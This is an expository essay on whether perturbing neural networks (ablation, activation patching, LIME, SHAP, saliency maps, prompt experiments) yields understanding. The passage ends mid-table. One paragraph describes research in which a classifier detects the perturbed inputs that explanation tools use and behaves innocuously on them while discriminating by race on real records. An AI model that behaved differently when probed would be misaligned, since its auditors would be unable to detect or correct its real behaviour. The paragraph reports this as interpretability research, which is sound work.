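# Whether perturbing trained neural networks yields understanding of their behaviour

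## Perturbation experiments and what counts as understanding

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values that training sets using examples. Image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots are neural networks. A perturbation is a deliberate change to a network's input, inner workings or training, made to see how its behaviour changes. Perturbation experiments are standard practice in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for the mechanisms by which trained networks produce their outputs. Researchers disagree about how much understanding these experiments bring, partly because they mean different things by "understanding".

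### A network and its numbers

We can write a neural network as f(x; w), where x is the input and w is the weights, or parameters, the numbers that training sets and that stay the same from one input to the next. For a language model, x is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with the input. The first layer turns x into a list of numbers h₁, the second turns h₁ into h₂, and so on up to the output.

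Training produces a network's weights by starting from random values and changing them step by step to reduce the network's errors. The gradient is the direction in which the errors would grow fastest, so each step goes roughly the opposite way. The optimiser, such as SGD, Adam or Muon, is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Hyperparameters are settings a person chooses beforehand, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which scales each step. A seed fixes the random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The trained weights are therefore w = T(D, λ, s), where T is the training procedure with its optimiser, D the data, λ the hyperparameters and s the seed. An experimenter can intervene at any point in this process.

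A component is any part of the network that an experiment treats as a single unit, such as a weight, a neuron (which computes a single activation), an attention head (which carries information between positions in the text) or a whole layer.

Researchers can inspect all of these numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens this to having a perfect map of someone's brain with an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the numbers still don't amount to an explanation or help anyone predict the response to a new prompt. The claim about prediction needs qualifying, because anyone who has the weights can predict any response exactly by running the network, although this only reproduces the behaviour that needs explaining.

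Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, prominent critics of the race to build more capable AI, make the same point with a car's differential in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on their site If Anyone Builds It. Someone who asks how the differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds wants to hear about the gears, not quantum fields, even though a quantum description is complete and correct.

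Nobody wrote a neural network's weights, so researchers can't ask a programmer what they do, as they could with an ordinary program. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes networks as grown rather than built, and researchers therefore fall back on the methods of natural science. On O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes the work as poking at parts of a model and switching them off to see whether a particular behaviour stops. He says this is how one would study a mouse, and mostly not how one would study a program.

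### What a perturbation experiment measures

The experimenter has four things to choose: what to change, by how much, which baseline to compare the result with, and which measure of behaviour to read. Call the measure m. The effect of the perturbation is then a subtraction:

effect = m(perturbed) − m(original)

Suppose a language model receives the prompt "The capital of France is" and assigns a probability of 0.80 to "Paris" as the next word. An experimenter sets the output of one attention head to zero, changes nothing else, and runs the same prompt again. The probability falls to 0.55 (both numbers are invented), so the effect is 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25. Researchers call this kind of removal ablation.

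If we replace the head's output with its average over many other prompts, instead of zero, the probability might fall only to 0.74, an effect of −0.06. We could also keep the zero but change the measure, so that m is 1 when "Paris" is the most likely next word and 0 when it isn't. "Paris" is still the most likely word at 0.55, so the effect is 0. All three results are correct, because the head's importance is undefined until we choose a replacement and a measure.

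The baseline is easy to get when the experiment perturbs a trained network, because the experimenter can run the same network on the same input without the change. It is harder to get when the experiment changes a training setting. The experimenter then has to train a second network for comparison, and two networks with different seeds will differ somewhat even if every other setting is identical.

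### From causes to explanations

A single non-zero effect proves that the perturbed component is a cause of the model's output, under the interventionist theory of causation that the philosopher James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this theory, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability distribution (the wording is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*). An intervention is a manipulation of C that affects E, if at all, only by a route through C. Hitchcock and Woodward note that controlled experiments in the world approximate this ideal. Experiments on a computer come about as close to it as possible, because the experimenter can alter one number, rerun the same input and know that nothing else was disturbed from outside. One subtraction was therefore enough to show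 that the attention head in the example is a cause of the model's confidence in "Paris".

Explanation is more demanding, because Woodward requires it to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". It must place the thing explained among its alternatives, as Woodward (1997) had already written, and show what determines which one occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the electric field around a long charged wire. Coulomb's law, together with the wire's shape and charge, gives the strength of the field. It also gives the field that would have resulted if someone had bent the wire into a loop. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field.

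Generalisations of this sort hold over a limited range, within which Woodward calls them invariant. Hooke's law (the force of a spring is proportional to its extension) fails if the spring is stretched until it breaks. A rule that a researcher infers from small changes to a network may also fail under large ones.

Of the two objections to Woodward that matter here, circularity is much the less important. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Making Things Happen* objects that the theory defines causation through intervention, which is itself a causal notion. The reviewer accepts Woodward's defence for a theory of how to test causal claims, but not for a theory of what they mean. People who ablate attention heads are testing causal claims, so the circularity is not a serious problem for them.

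The other objection, from the philosophers Franklin-Hall and Weslake, is that if answering more what-if questions makes an explanation better, the lowest-level description is always the best one. For a neural network, that description is the full list of weights and the rules for computing with them. It answers every what-if question about the finished network, because anyone can make the change and run the network. Woodward's criterion, taken alone, would therefore make the file of weights the best possible explanation of the model, which hardly anybody would accept.

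A requirement for brevity is missing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge explanations partly by how well they compress, and the companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), holds that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. A prediction about a perturbation experiment therefore shows understanding only if it is made before the run and derived from something far shorter than the network.

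### The radio and the cash register

Biologists had a version of this problem long before interpretability researchers did. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined his colleagues using their usual methods to study a broken transistor radio. They remove components one at a time from working radios. By chance, a postdoc finds a wire whose removal stops the music and traces it to a long extendable object, which they name the Most Important Component. A rival then finds a graphite object that some radios need instead. The researchers argue until someone finds the switch that selects between the two objects.

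In the end the biologists have a complete catalogue of parts, connections and the consequences of each removal, and Lazebnik asks: "Can the information that we accumulated help us to repair the radio?" Sometimes it can. If a part has visibly burnt out, they can swap it. If several tunable parts have drifted out of adjustment, the catalogue is close to useless, since neither the look of the parts nor their wiring shows the fault. A trained repairman could fix it all the same. Lazebnik puts the difference down to language: engineers have a standard, quantitative notation for circuits, and biologists have diagrams with arrows. (The parallel with networks is uncomfortable. A neural network consists almost entirely of tunable parts.)

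Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the thought experiment to a real chip. They added a stricter test of understanding than repair, which is whether one can describe a part's inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough that a synthetic replacement would work.

The neuroscientist David Marr asked for something similar twenty years before Lazebnik. *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (Marr, 1982), distinguishes three levels at which one has to understand any information-processing device, and explains them with a cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds, because the rules people find fair for combining prices turn out to define addition. The middle level is the algorithm and how it represents numbers, for instance decimal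 digits added from the right with a carry. The bottom level is the wheels or transistors that carry out the algorithm.

Marr complained that the neuroscience of his day described the behaviour of cells without explaining it. Physiologists had found cells in the visual cortex that respond to hands. He argued that if they had known how such a cell works, they should have been able to program a hand detector, and they couldn't.

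### Four grades of understanding

These older ideas suggest a scale for grading the result of any perturbation experiment. The division into four grades is specific to this reference. Marr's cash register is again the example, this time examined by someone who has never seen its plans.

1. **Locating what matters.** Taking out a certain wheel spoils some totals, and taking out a certain screw spoils none. Jonas and Kording regard knowledge of this kind as only the most nascent step.
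2. **Predicting untested perturbations.** Before trying it, the investigator can say that without the wheel 3 + 4 will still come to 7 but 7 + 5 will come to 2. This is Woodward's requirement, with the proviso that the prediction may not come from running the machine.
3. **Stating the mechanism.** The wheel passes a one to the tens column whenever the units go past nine. The statement names the parts, what each does and how their arrangement produces the behaviour.
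4. **Repairing or building to specification.** The investigator can cut a new wheel, or build a register that carries at twelve. Here Lazebnik's test and Marr's meet.

The grades usually come in this order, but the biologists who swap the burnt part make a repair without knowing what the part does. The fourth grade therefore includes the words "to specification", meaning that the investigator states in advance what the repaired system will do and what will stay the same.

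Philosophers disagree most about what the third grade requires. An input-output effect isn't enough, because a drug trial can show that a drug cures people without showing how it works. Carl Craver holds that even the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse was only a "mechanism sketch", because it left out the molecular workings of the channels in the cell membrane. Others reply that leaving detail out can improve an explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, deny that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. That seems right, and it means that a claim at the third grade has to be justified by what it contributes at the second and fourth.

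### Deep Blue and the distance still to go

Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as their standard for understanding. They write that its engineers could have said exactly what every number in the program meant, and predicted "with some confidence" how changing one would change the program's behaviour. They estimate that interpretability has not reached even a thousandth of that level, but acknowledge that they did not calculate the figure.

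The builders' own documents support the claim about meaning, at least for the machine's knowledge of chess. Slides on the chip's design from Hot Chips, a conference on processors, say the aim was to take every evaluation term from chess books and add terms for each known weakness of chess computers. The claim about prediction is less secure. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, credit the victory to several factors, including massively parallel search and a complex evaluation function. The machine searched about 200 million positions a second. An engineer could say that raising a given term would make it guard its king more carefully, but finding out which move it would then play in a given position would often have meant running the search. Deep Blue is therefore a fair standard for the third and fourth grades and a weaker one for the second.

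No well-informed person claims that networks have met this standard. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, answered that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false.

But some progress has impressed the sceptics too. Yudkowsky describes applauding a demonstration by the research lab Transluce. A small language model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, had answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers looked up which activations were strongest when it answered and what kinds of text usually triggered them. These included text about the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, and in a list of dates or verses 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses,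 the model answered correctly. On the scale above, this is the first grade plus a repair of one error. Yudkowsky and Soares don't report how the model then did on questions about dates, which the fourth grade would require. Yudkowsky commented that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line Python program.

Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, is more hopeful. "We're well ahead of where we were five years ago," he told Quanta Magazine in 2025. By copying activations from one run into another, researchers have pinpointed where a model stores certain facts, and they have worked out some of the procedures by which models do simple arithmetic or retrieve a word from earlier in a sentence. The same article lists complications, including networks that compensate when a part is removed. Wattenberg doesn't really contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, since he is describing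 the field's progress so far and they are describing how far it remains from the understanding people had of Deep Blue.

The newest evidence concerns the meaning of single neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that networks look opaque largely because of poor tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives his best-known example, a neuron in an image model that fires for foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had thought this mixture was arbitrary, but Cammarata thinks the neuron detects pointy things; it also fires for cats' faces but not for a dobermann's. He estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. His preliminary figure for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is near 90%, but Zvi Mowshowitz,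 in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Nanda doubts that finding a neuron's main meaning guarantees an explanation of everything the neuron does, since it may do something else in combination with others.

Even if the count is correct, it bears on only half of the Deep Blue comparison. The label "pointy things" describes only when a neuron is active. Researchers have to perturb the neuron to find out whether the network would fail to detect pointy things without it.

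Each perturbation experiment adds one measured effect to a list. The list contains answers only to what-if questions that someone has already tested on the network, while an explanation lets a person answer new ones. Lists of effects are easy to produce. An engineer who spends a week trying out learning rates ends up with one, and every entry can be accurate without the list containing a rule that predicts the next entry. Whether perturbing a network yields understanding therefore depends on what it takes to get from ten thousand measured differences to an account short enough to hold in the head, and on whether that account correctly predicts the result of the next experiment.

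## Changing the input

The input is the easiest thing to perturb, because the experimenter can do it by running the network, without access to the weights. Most of the methods therefore also work on a model that is available only through a web interface. They usually produce an attribution, which gives each part of the input, called a feature, a score meant to show how much it contributed to the output. Researchers measure the computation a method needs in model calls, where one call is one run of the network on one input.

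### Occlusion and LIME

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus tested whether an image classifier was identifying the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They covered one part of the photograph at a time with a grey square and recorded the classifier's output. This method, called occlusion, produces a heat map that is hottest where covering the photograph most reduced the score for the correct class. A 7 by 7 grid of positions requires 49 calls to the classifier per image, the same number Lei You lists for occlusion in *DECAF* (2026).

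Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time. If a photograph shows two dogs, covering either one may leave the score for "dog" as high as before, and the heat map then marks neither dog as important.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method that removes many pieces at once. It is called LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and works like this:

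1. Cut the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of the pieces deleted or greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its output f(z), where z lists which pieces are present (1) and absent (0).
4. Give each copy a weight π(z), which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
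5. Fit a linear model g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … that makes the weighted error, the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², as small as possible while using only a few pieces.

The output is a short list of pieces with their coefficients φ. The method calls the model once per copy. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a model built from decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop, whereas each explanation of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. The copies are random, so a second run can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this source of uncertainty.

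The best-known flaw found with LIME was in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier's 94% accuracy on posts held back for testing didn't reveal the flaw, but LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

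The choice of pieces limits what LIME can find. Its inventors give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of present and absent patches can explain that label, because every patch of the photograph is sepia.

### Shapley values

LIME's weights π(z) are a matter of judgement, and different weights give different coefficients. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses game theory to justify a choice of weights from first principles. The economist Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its players when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. Lundberg and Lee treat the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

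Let F be the set of all features, and v(S) the output when only the features in S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of adding the features in which exactly the members of S come before feature i. The second is the change in output when i is added to S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding i, taken over all possible orders.

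Lundberg and Lee prove that among linear explanations of this form, only the Shapley values have all three of these properties: the values add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They call their version SHAP. They also derive the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. A copy that keeps s of M features gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s)·s·(M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. The weight is infinite for the empty input and the full one, so the fitted model must match the original model's output exactly on both.

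An exact SHAP calculation runs the model on every subset of the M input features. This takes 2ᴹ calls, or more than a million for a 20-word sentence, so in practice SHAP uses a sample of the subsets.

### The phrase "not bad"

A sentiment model scores text from negative to positive. It might score an empty text 0, "not" −0.4, "bad" −0.8 and "not bad" +0.5.

Deleting "not" from "not bad" lowers the sentiment score from 0.5 to −0.8, a drop of 1.3. Deleting "bad" instead lowers it to −0.4, a drop of 0.9. The drops add up to 2.2, although the original score was only 0.5. Both drops include the same loss, because either deletion destroys the phrase that makes the text positive.

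The Shapley values average each word's effect over the two orders in which the words can be added. If "not" comes first, it changes the score by −0.4 and "bad" then adds 0.9. If "bad" comes first, it changes the score by −0.8 and "not" then adds 1.3. The average is (−0.4 + 1.3)/2 = 0.45 for "not" and (−0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.05 for "bad", and these do add up to 0.5.

With weights of 1 for the full phrase, 0.5 for each single word and 0.1 for the empty text, LIME gives coefficients of 0.96 and 0.56. These lie between the deletion effects (1.3 and 0.9) and the SHAP values (0.45 and 0.05). The coefficients approach the deletion effects as we lower the weight of the empty text towards zero. They equal the SHAP values if we require the fitted model to match the original model's outputs for both the empty text and the full phrase, as SHAP does.

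| Method | "not" | "bad" | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word on its own | −0.4 | −0.8 | What does the word score with nothing around it? |
| Deletion | 1.3 | 0.9 | How far does this phrase's score drop without the word? |
| LIME (weights as above) | 0.96 | 0.56 | What is the slope of the best linear fit near this phrase? |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.05 | How much does the word add on average, over both orders? |

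The methods disagree because they measure different things, and all eight numbers are correct. The most misleading is 0.05, because it suggests that "bad" hardly matters, when it is the average of a large negative change and a large positive one. Using the Shapley values to predict the score of "bad" alone gives 0.05, but the model gives −0.8. A list with one number per word cannot reproduce the scores of all four texts. That requires a third term, so that the score is the sum of −0.4 for "not", −0.8 for "bad", and +1.7 when both are present.

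*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects cases in which SHAP scores mislead about which features matter, and argues that the main conclusions of the many publications built on the SHAP tool need reassessing. That seems right for any publication that took a score near zero to mean the feature is irrelevant, but it is too sweeping for those that reported the scores as averages, which is what they are.

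### Learned masks

Instead of trying out deletions at random, an experimenter can search for the most damaging one. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi did this in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017). Their mask gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to blur it. Starting from some mask, they adjust the numbers step by step, using gradients, to minimise

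(the class's score on the blurred image) + β × (the size of the blurred area)

where β sets how much a larger area counts against the mask. What comes out is a small region whose blurring stops the network from recognising the object. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, and a search can easily run to hundreds of steps. It also needs the network's gradients, which a web interface doesn't usually provide.

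Anyone can check the result by blurring the region and looking at the score. In a picture of a truck, a competing method had highlighted the back bumper. Covering the bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring the region found by Fong and Vedaldi's search lowered it sharply. In another picture, the search selected a spoon instead of the expected jar of sauce, which suggests the network had learned the wrong association.

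Without constraints, the search finds scattered specks that disrupt the classifier's prediction without covering anything a person would call evidence. Fong and Vedaldi therefore use a coarse, smooth mask and jitter the image during the search. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes these techniques as key to visually compelling explanations, so some of the tidiness of the result comes from them rather than from the network.

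*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes β. It fixes the mask's area, finds the smooth mask of that area that keeps the output highest, and then reports the smallest area at which the output reaches a chosen level.

### Inputs the network never saw

All of these methods need a way to make a feature absent, and networks rarely have one. Covering the dog in a photograph with a grey square hides the dog but also adds the square, and the training data may have contained no images like that. If the score drops, the cause may be the missing dog or the square. This is the off-distribution problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the model's behaviour on such inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation".

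Choosing a different filler changes the problem but doesn't solve it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) explains that zeros and averages add artificial information, such as black or grey dots, while blurring removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They computed an attribution for every image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with an uninformative value, trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with these replacements, any loss of accuracy had to come from the lost information rather than from unfamiliar input. Many popular attribution methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

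This was a damaging result, but ROAR has a weakness of its own, because it tests a retrained network instead of the original. Suppose the centre and the edge of a picture are each enough to identify the class, and the original network used only the centre. An attribution that correctly picks the centre will score badly on ROAR, since the new network can learn to use the edge once the centre is removed. ROAR is therefore a better test of where the information lies in the data than of how a particular network uses it. It also requires training new networks, whereas other tests only need to run the original.

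Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) then turned the problem into an attack in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. The perturbed copies these methods rely on look different from real records, so a second classifier can learn to tell them apart. The researchers built a model that judged real people by race but switched to a harmless rule whenever it received a perturbed copy. LIME and SHAP mostly query the model on such copies, so their explanations reflected the harmless rule. Few developers would build such a model, but a network that wasn't designed to deceive may also treat perturbed copies differently from real records.

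Frye and colleagues replied with on-manifold Shapley values, which are computed only from realistic inputs. Their method replaces missing features with values that plausibly go with the features still present, rather than values drawn from anywhere in the data. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP this way, and assumed that the features were independent only to make the calculation easier. The method requires a second model to supply the plausible values, and someone has to check that model too.

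The on-manifold method has another drawback, which matters more here. Suppose a model receives a person's height in centimetres and again in inches, and uses only the centimetres. In realistic data each number determines the other, so the on-manifold method splits the credit equally between them. Yet changing the inches alone would never change the output, so on Woodward's account of causation the inches are not a cause of it. On-manifold values describe what a feature reveals about the output, which is useful, but not what would happen if somebody intervened on that feature alone. To find that out, an experimenter has to give the network inconsistent inputs, such as a person who is 180 centimetres and 60 inches tall.

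In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint with machine-checked proofs, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show that when features rise and fall together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The order of two such features is effectively random. They propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models, which gives a steadier result but describes the ensemble rather than any single network.

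For language models, the cleanest solution so far is to train the network to recognise missing input. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) learned by filling in masked tokens, so for that model the mask token does mean "no information here". Ordinary language models, which learn by predicting the next token, have no equivalent. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity* nevertheless replaces words with a mask token and says that this introduces no off-distribution artefacts, which is hard to accept for any model that was not trained with the token. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, blurs parts of the image and replaces words of the question with filler tokens. It removes them in at most 20 groups, because removing them one at a time would take one model call per token.

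Lei You has measured how much a model's response can depend on the way an input is uncovered. DECAF takes two images that differ in one respect, such as the background, and uncovers both gradually. At each stage it subtracts the model's output on one image from its output on the other. If the difference has the same direction as when both images are fully visible, it counts as evidence, and if it has the opposite direction, it counts as contradiction. If the two complete images get nearly the same output, any difference at an earlier stage counts as fragility. An ordinary perturbation score would have combined all of these into a single number. Changing only the way the images were uncovered raised the total response by nearly 80%, with evidence barely changing and fragility growing more than fourfold.

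In an audit of 72 image classifiers, the largest of the three components matched the model's separately measured behaviour in 96.4% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the size of the response alone. The second figure is low partly because the audit deliberately compared cases with nearly identical response sizes, so size could do little to distinguish them. The researcher You cautions that fragility alone doesn't show whether off-distribution inputs are the cause.

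### Fragile saliency maps

A tiny change to the input avoids the grey-square problem. The gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels gives the effect of an infinitesimal change to each pixel, and computing it takes only one forward and one backward pass. A saliency map plots these effects as an image.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested the stability of saliency maps using 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel's value by 8, a change that people can hardly see. The network's classifications stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Deliberately chosen changes altered the maps more. In one photograph of a trailer truck, such a change shifted the map's focus to a cloud above the truck, while the network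 still classified the image as "trailer truck".

Each saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at its own image, and the sensitivity really does differ between the two images, so Ghorbani and colleagues reject the conclusion that the maps are broken. A deep network's output surface has so many creases that a small change to the input can move it onto a facet with a different slope. But the slope at a single point can't establish that the network based its decision on a particular region, which is how a doctor might read the map.

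### When an attribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2022) formalises complaints of this sort as a theorem. Under two assumptions, someone who sees only the attribution can do no better than random guessing when answering a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether the output will rise if a certain feature increases a little.

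One assumption is that the method is complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of pieces, its attributions are the sum of the attributions for each piece. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. The other assumption is that the class of possible models is moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy.

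A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is x = 0 and the actual input is x = 1. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1 and continuing down. Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness requires the attribution to be 1 in both cases. But raising x slightly from 1 increases A's output and decreases B's, so we can't use the attribution to predict the direction of the change.

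The theorem shows that attributions can fail in this way, not that they fail on every network. A given network may resemble model A, but the user can't tell whether it does from the attribution alone.

The proof doesn't apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere, or to gradients when the question is about very small changes. It also doesn't cover occlusion and LIME, which aren't generally complete, but the "not bad" example shows that a method outside the proof can still mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues favour deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that differ in that respect. This brute-force approach can beat far more complicated attribution methods.

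### Experiments with prompts

Language model researchers had already been doing something similar in controlled prompt experiments. The researcher writes a prompt, changes one element, such as a number or the wording of an instruction, holds everything else fixed and compares the answers over many test items. The output is a success rate or a probability for each version. Each version needs one model call per item, so 25 versions of a task with 100 items each take 2,500 calls. Because each version is ordinary text, the off-distribution problem is much milder than with masks. Programs can also write the variants. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes one such program, Polyjuice, which generates realistic altered versions of a sentence.

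In their 2025 position paper *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan argue that studying a model by changing its input is a behavioural science in its own right. They write that if we met an intelligent alien species, playing card games with it would teach us things that dissection would not easily show. They claim that prompting uncovered nearly every major ability of language models, including their better reasoning when told to work step by step.

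The best example of changing the input is an experiment by McCoy and colleagues on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The model could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did drastically worse on others. A system that simply moved each letter along by n places would find every n about equally easy, so the experiment counts against that hypothesis. It also suggests a short rule, that performance follows how common a task is in the training text. This rule is a better kind of result than a heat map because it makes predictions about untried ciphers and tasks, and those predictions could turn out to be wrong. For example, newer models may well handle every shift, in which case the rule would be wrong about them.

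The usual objection to prompting as a method is that trivial changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers drastically. Holtzman and Tan reply that this sensitivity is evidence of what the model infers from a small amount of context. A comma that means nothing to a person might have appeared alongside correct answers in the training text. Their reply is fair if researchers can predict which changes will matter. Otherwise, the sensitivity makes it easy to reword a prompt until it gives the result they hoped for. Holtzman and Tan also concede that researchers easily mistake their own understanding of a word for the model's.

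### The grades that input perturbation reaches

Input perturbation achieves the first grade of understanding, locating what matters, but the result always depends on what replaces the original input and what question is asked. Attributions do badly at the second grade, predicting the effects of untested perturbations. They get "bad" wrong in a two-word text, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem rules out any general guarantee for attribution methods that are complete and linear. Controlled prompting does better when it produces a rule like the one about common ciphers, and to that extent Holtzman and Tan are right to call it a science.

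Changing the input sometimes allows repairs as well. Ribeiro and colleagues gave LIME's explanations to people with no expertise in machine learning, who greatly improved a newsgroup classifier by choosing words for it to ignore. They didn't need to know how the classifier combined the words, much as Lazebnik's biologists could replace a burnt-out part in a radio without knowing how the radio worked.

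Changing the input can't achieve the third grade, stating the mechanism, however many calls are made. One cash register might add with wheels while another looks up each total in a stored table. If their totals agree on every possible purchase, no experiment on the keys can tell them apart without someone opening the case.

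## Changing internal activations

Researchers can study the inside of a neural network by reading its activations and changing them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes approaches that only observe a network's inner workings from approaches that intervene on them. Only an intervention can show whether a behaviour depends on a given activation.

Most of the experiments below use transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer adds two contributions to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. If h is the residual stream, a the attention contribution and m the MLP contribution, then after layer l

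hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

An experimenter can pause the computation at any point, change one of these terms and let the rest of the network continue. There are three common ways to do it:

- **Ablation** replaces an activation with a neutral value, such as zero.
- **Activation patching** replaces it with the value that the same activation had when the network processed a different input.
- **Steering** adds a chosen list of numbers to it.

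### Patching one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find out where a language model recalls facts. Their version, causal tracing, needs three runs:

1. **Clean run.** Give the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and store all the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the numbers that represent the words "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
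3. **Patched run.** Repeat the corrupted run with the same noise, but at one chosen layer and token overwrite the activation with its value from the clean run. Suppose the probability rises to 0.46.

The first two probabilities come from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, and the third is invented. The share of the behaviour that the patch restored is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.46 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.50

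so this one activation was enough to bring back half of the lost probability. Repeating the third step for every layer and token gives a grid of shares, which is a map of where the information about the Space Needle passes through the network. In practice, experimenters often restore five or ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer tends to have little effect.

Activation patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the network that deal with the landmark. Patching in activations from the Italian translation finds the parts that register the language, but may miss those that recall the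 fact, because recall could work the same way in both languages.

The choice of measure also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend using the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Logits are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Probabilities can hide components that work against the right answer. If the corrupted run has already reduced the probability of "Seattle" to 0.001, a harmful component can barely reduce it further.

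### Five replacement values

Ablation needs no second prompt, but the researcher has to choose the neutral value. For example, an invented component outputs 2 on three quarters of inputs and 10 on the rest. The later layers output A if they receive a value between 1 and 3, and B if it is above 3. Values below 1 never occurred in training, and the later layers output nonsense if they receive one. The table shows the share of answers that change under each replacement value.

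| Replacement | Value the later layers receive | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
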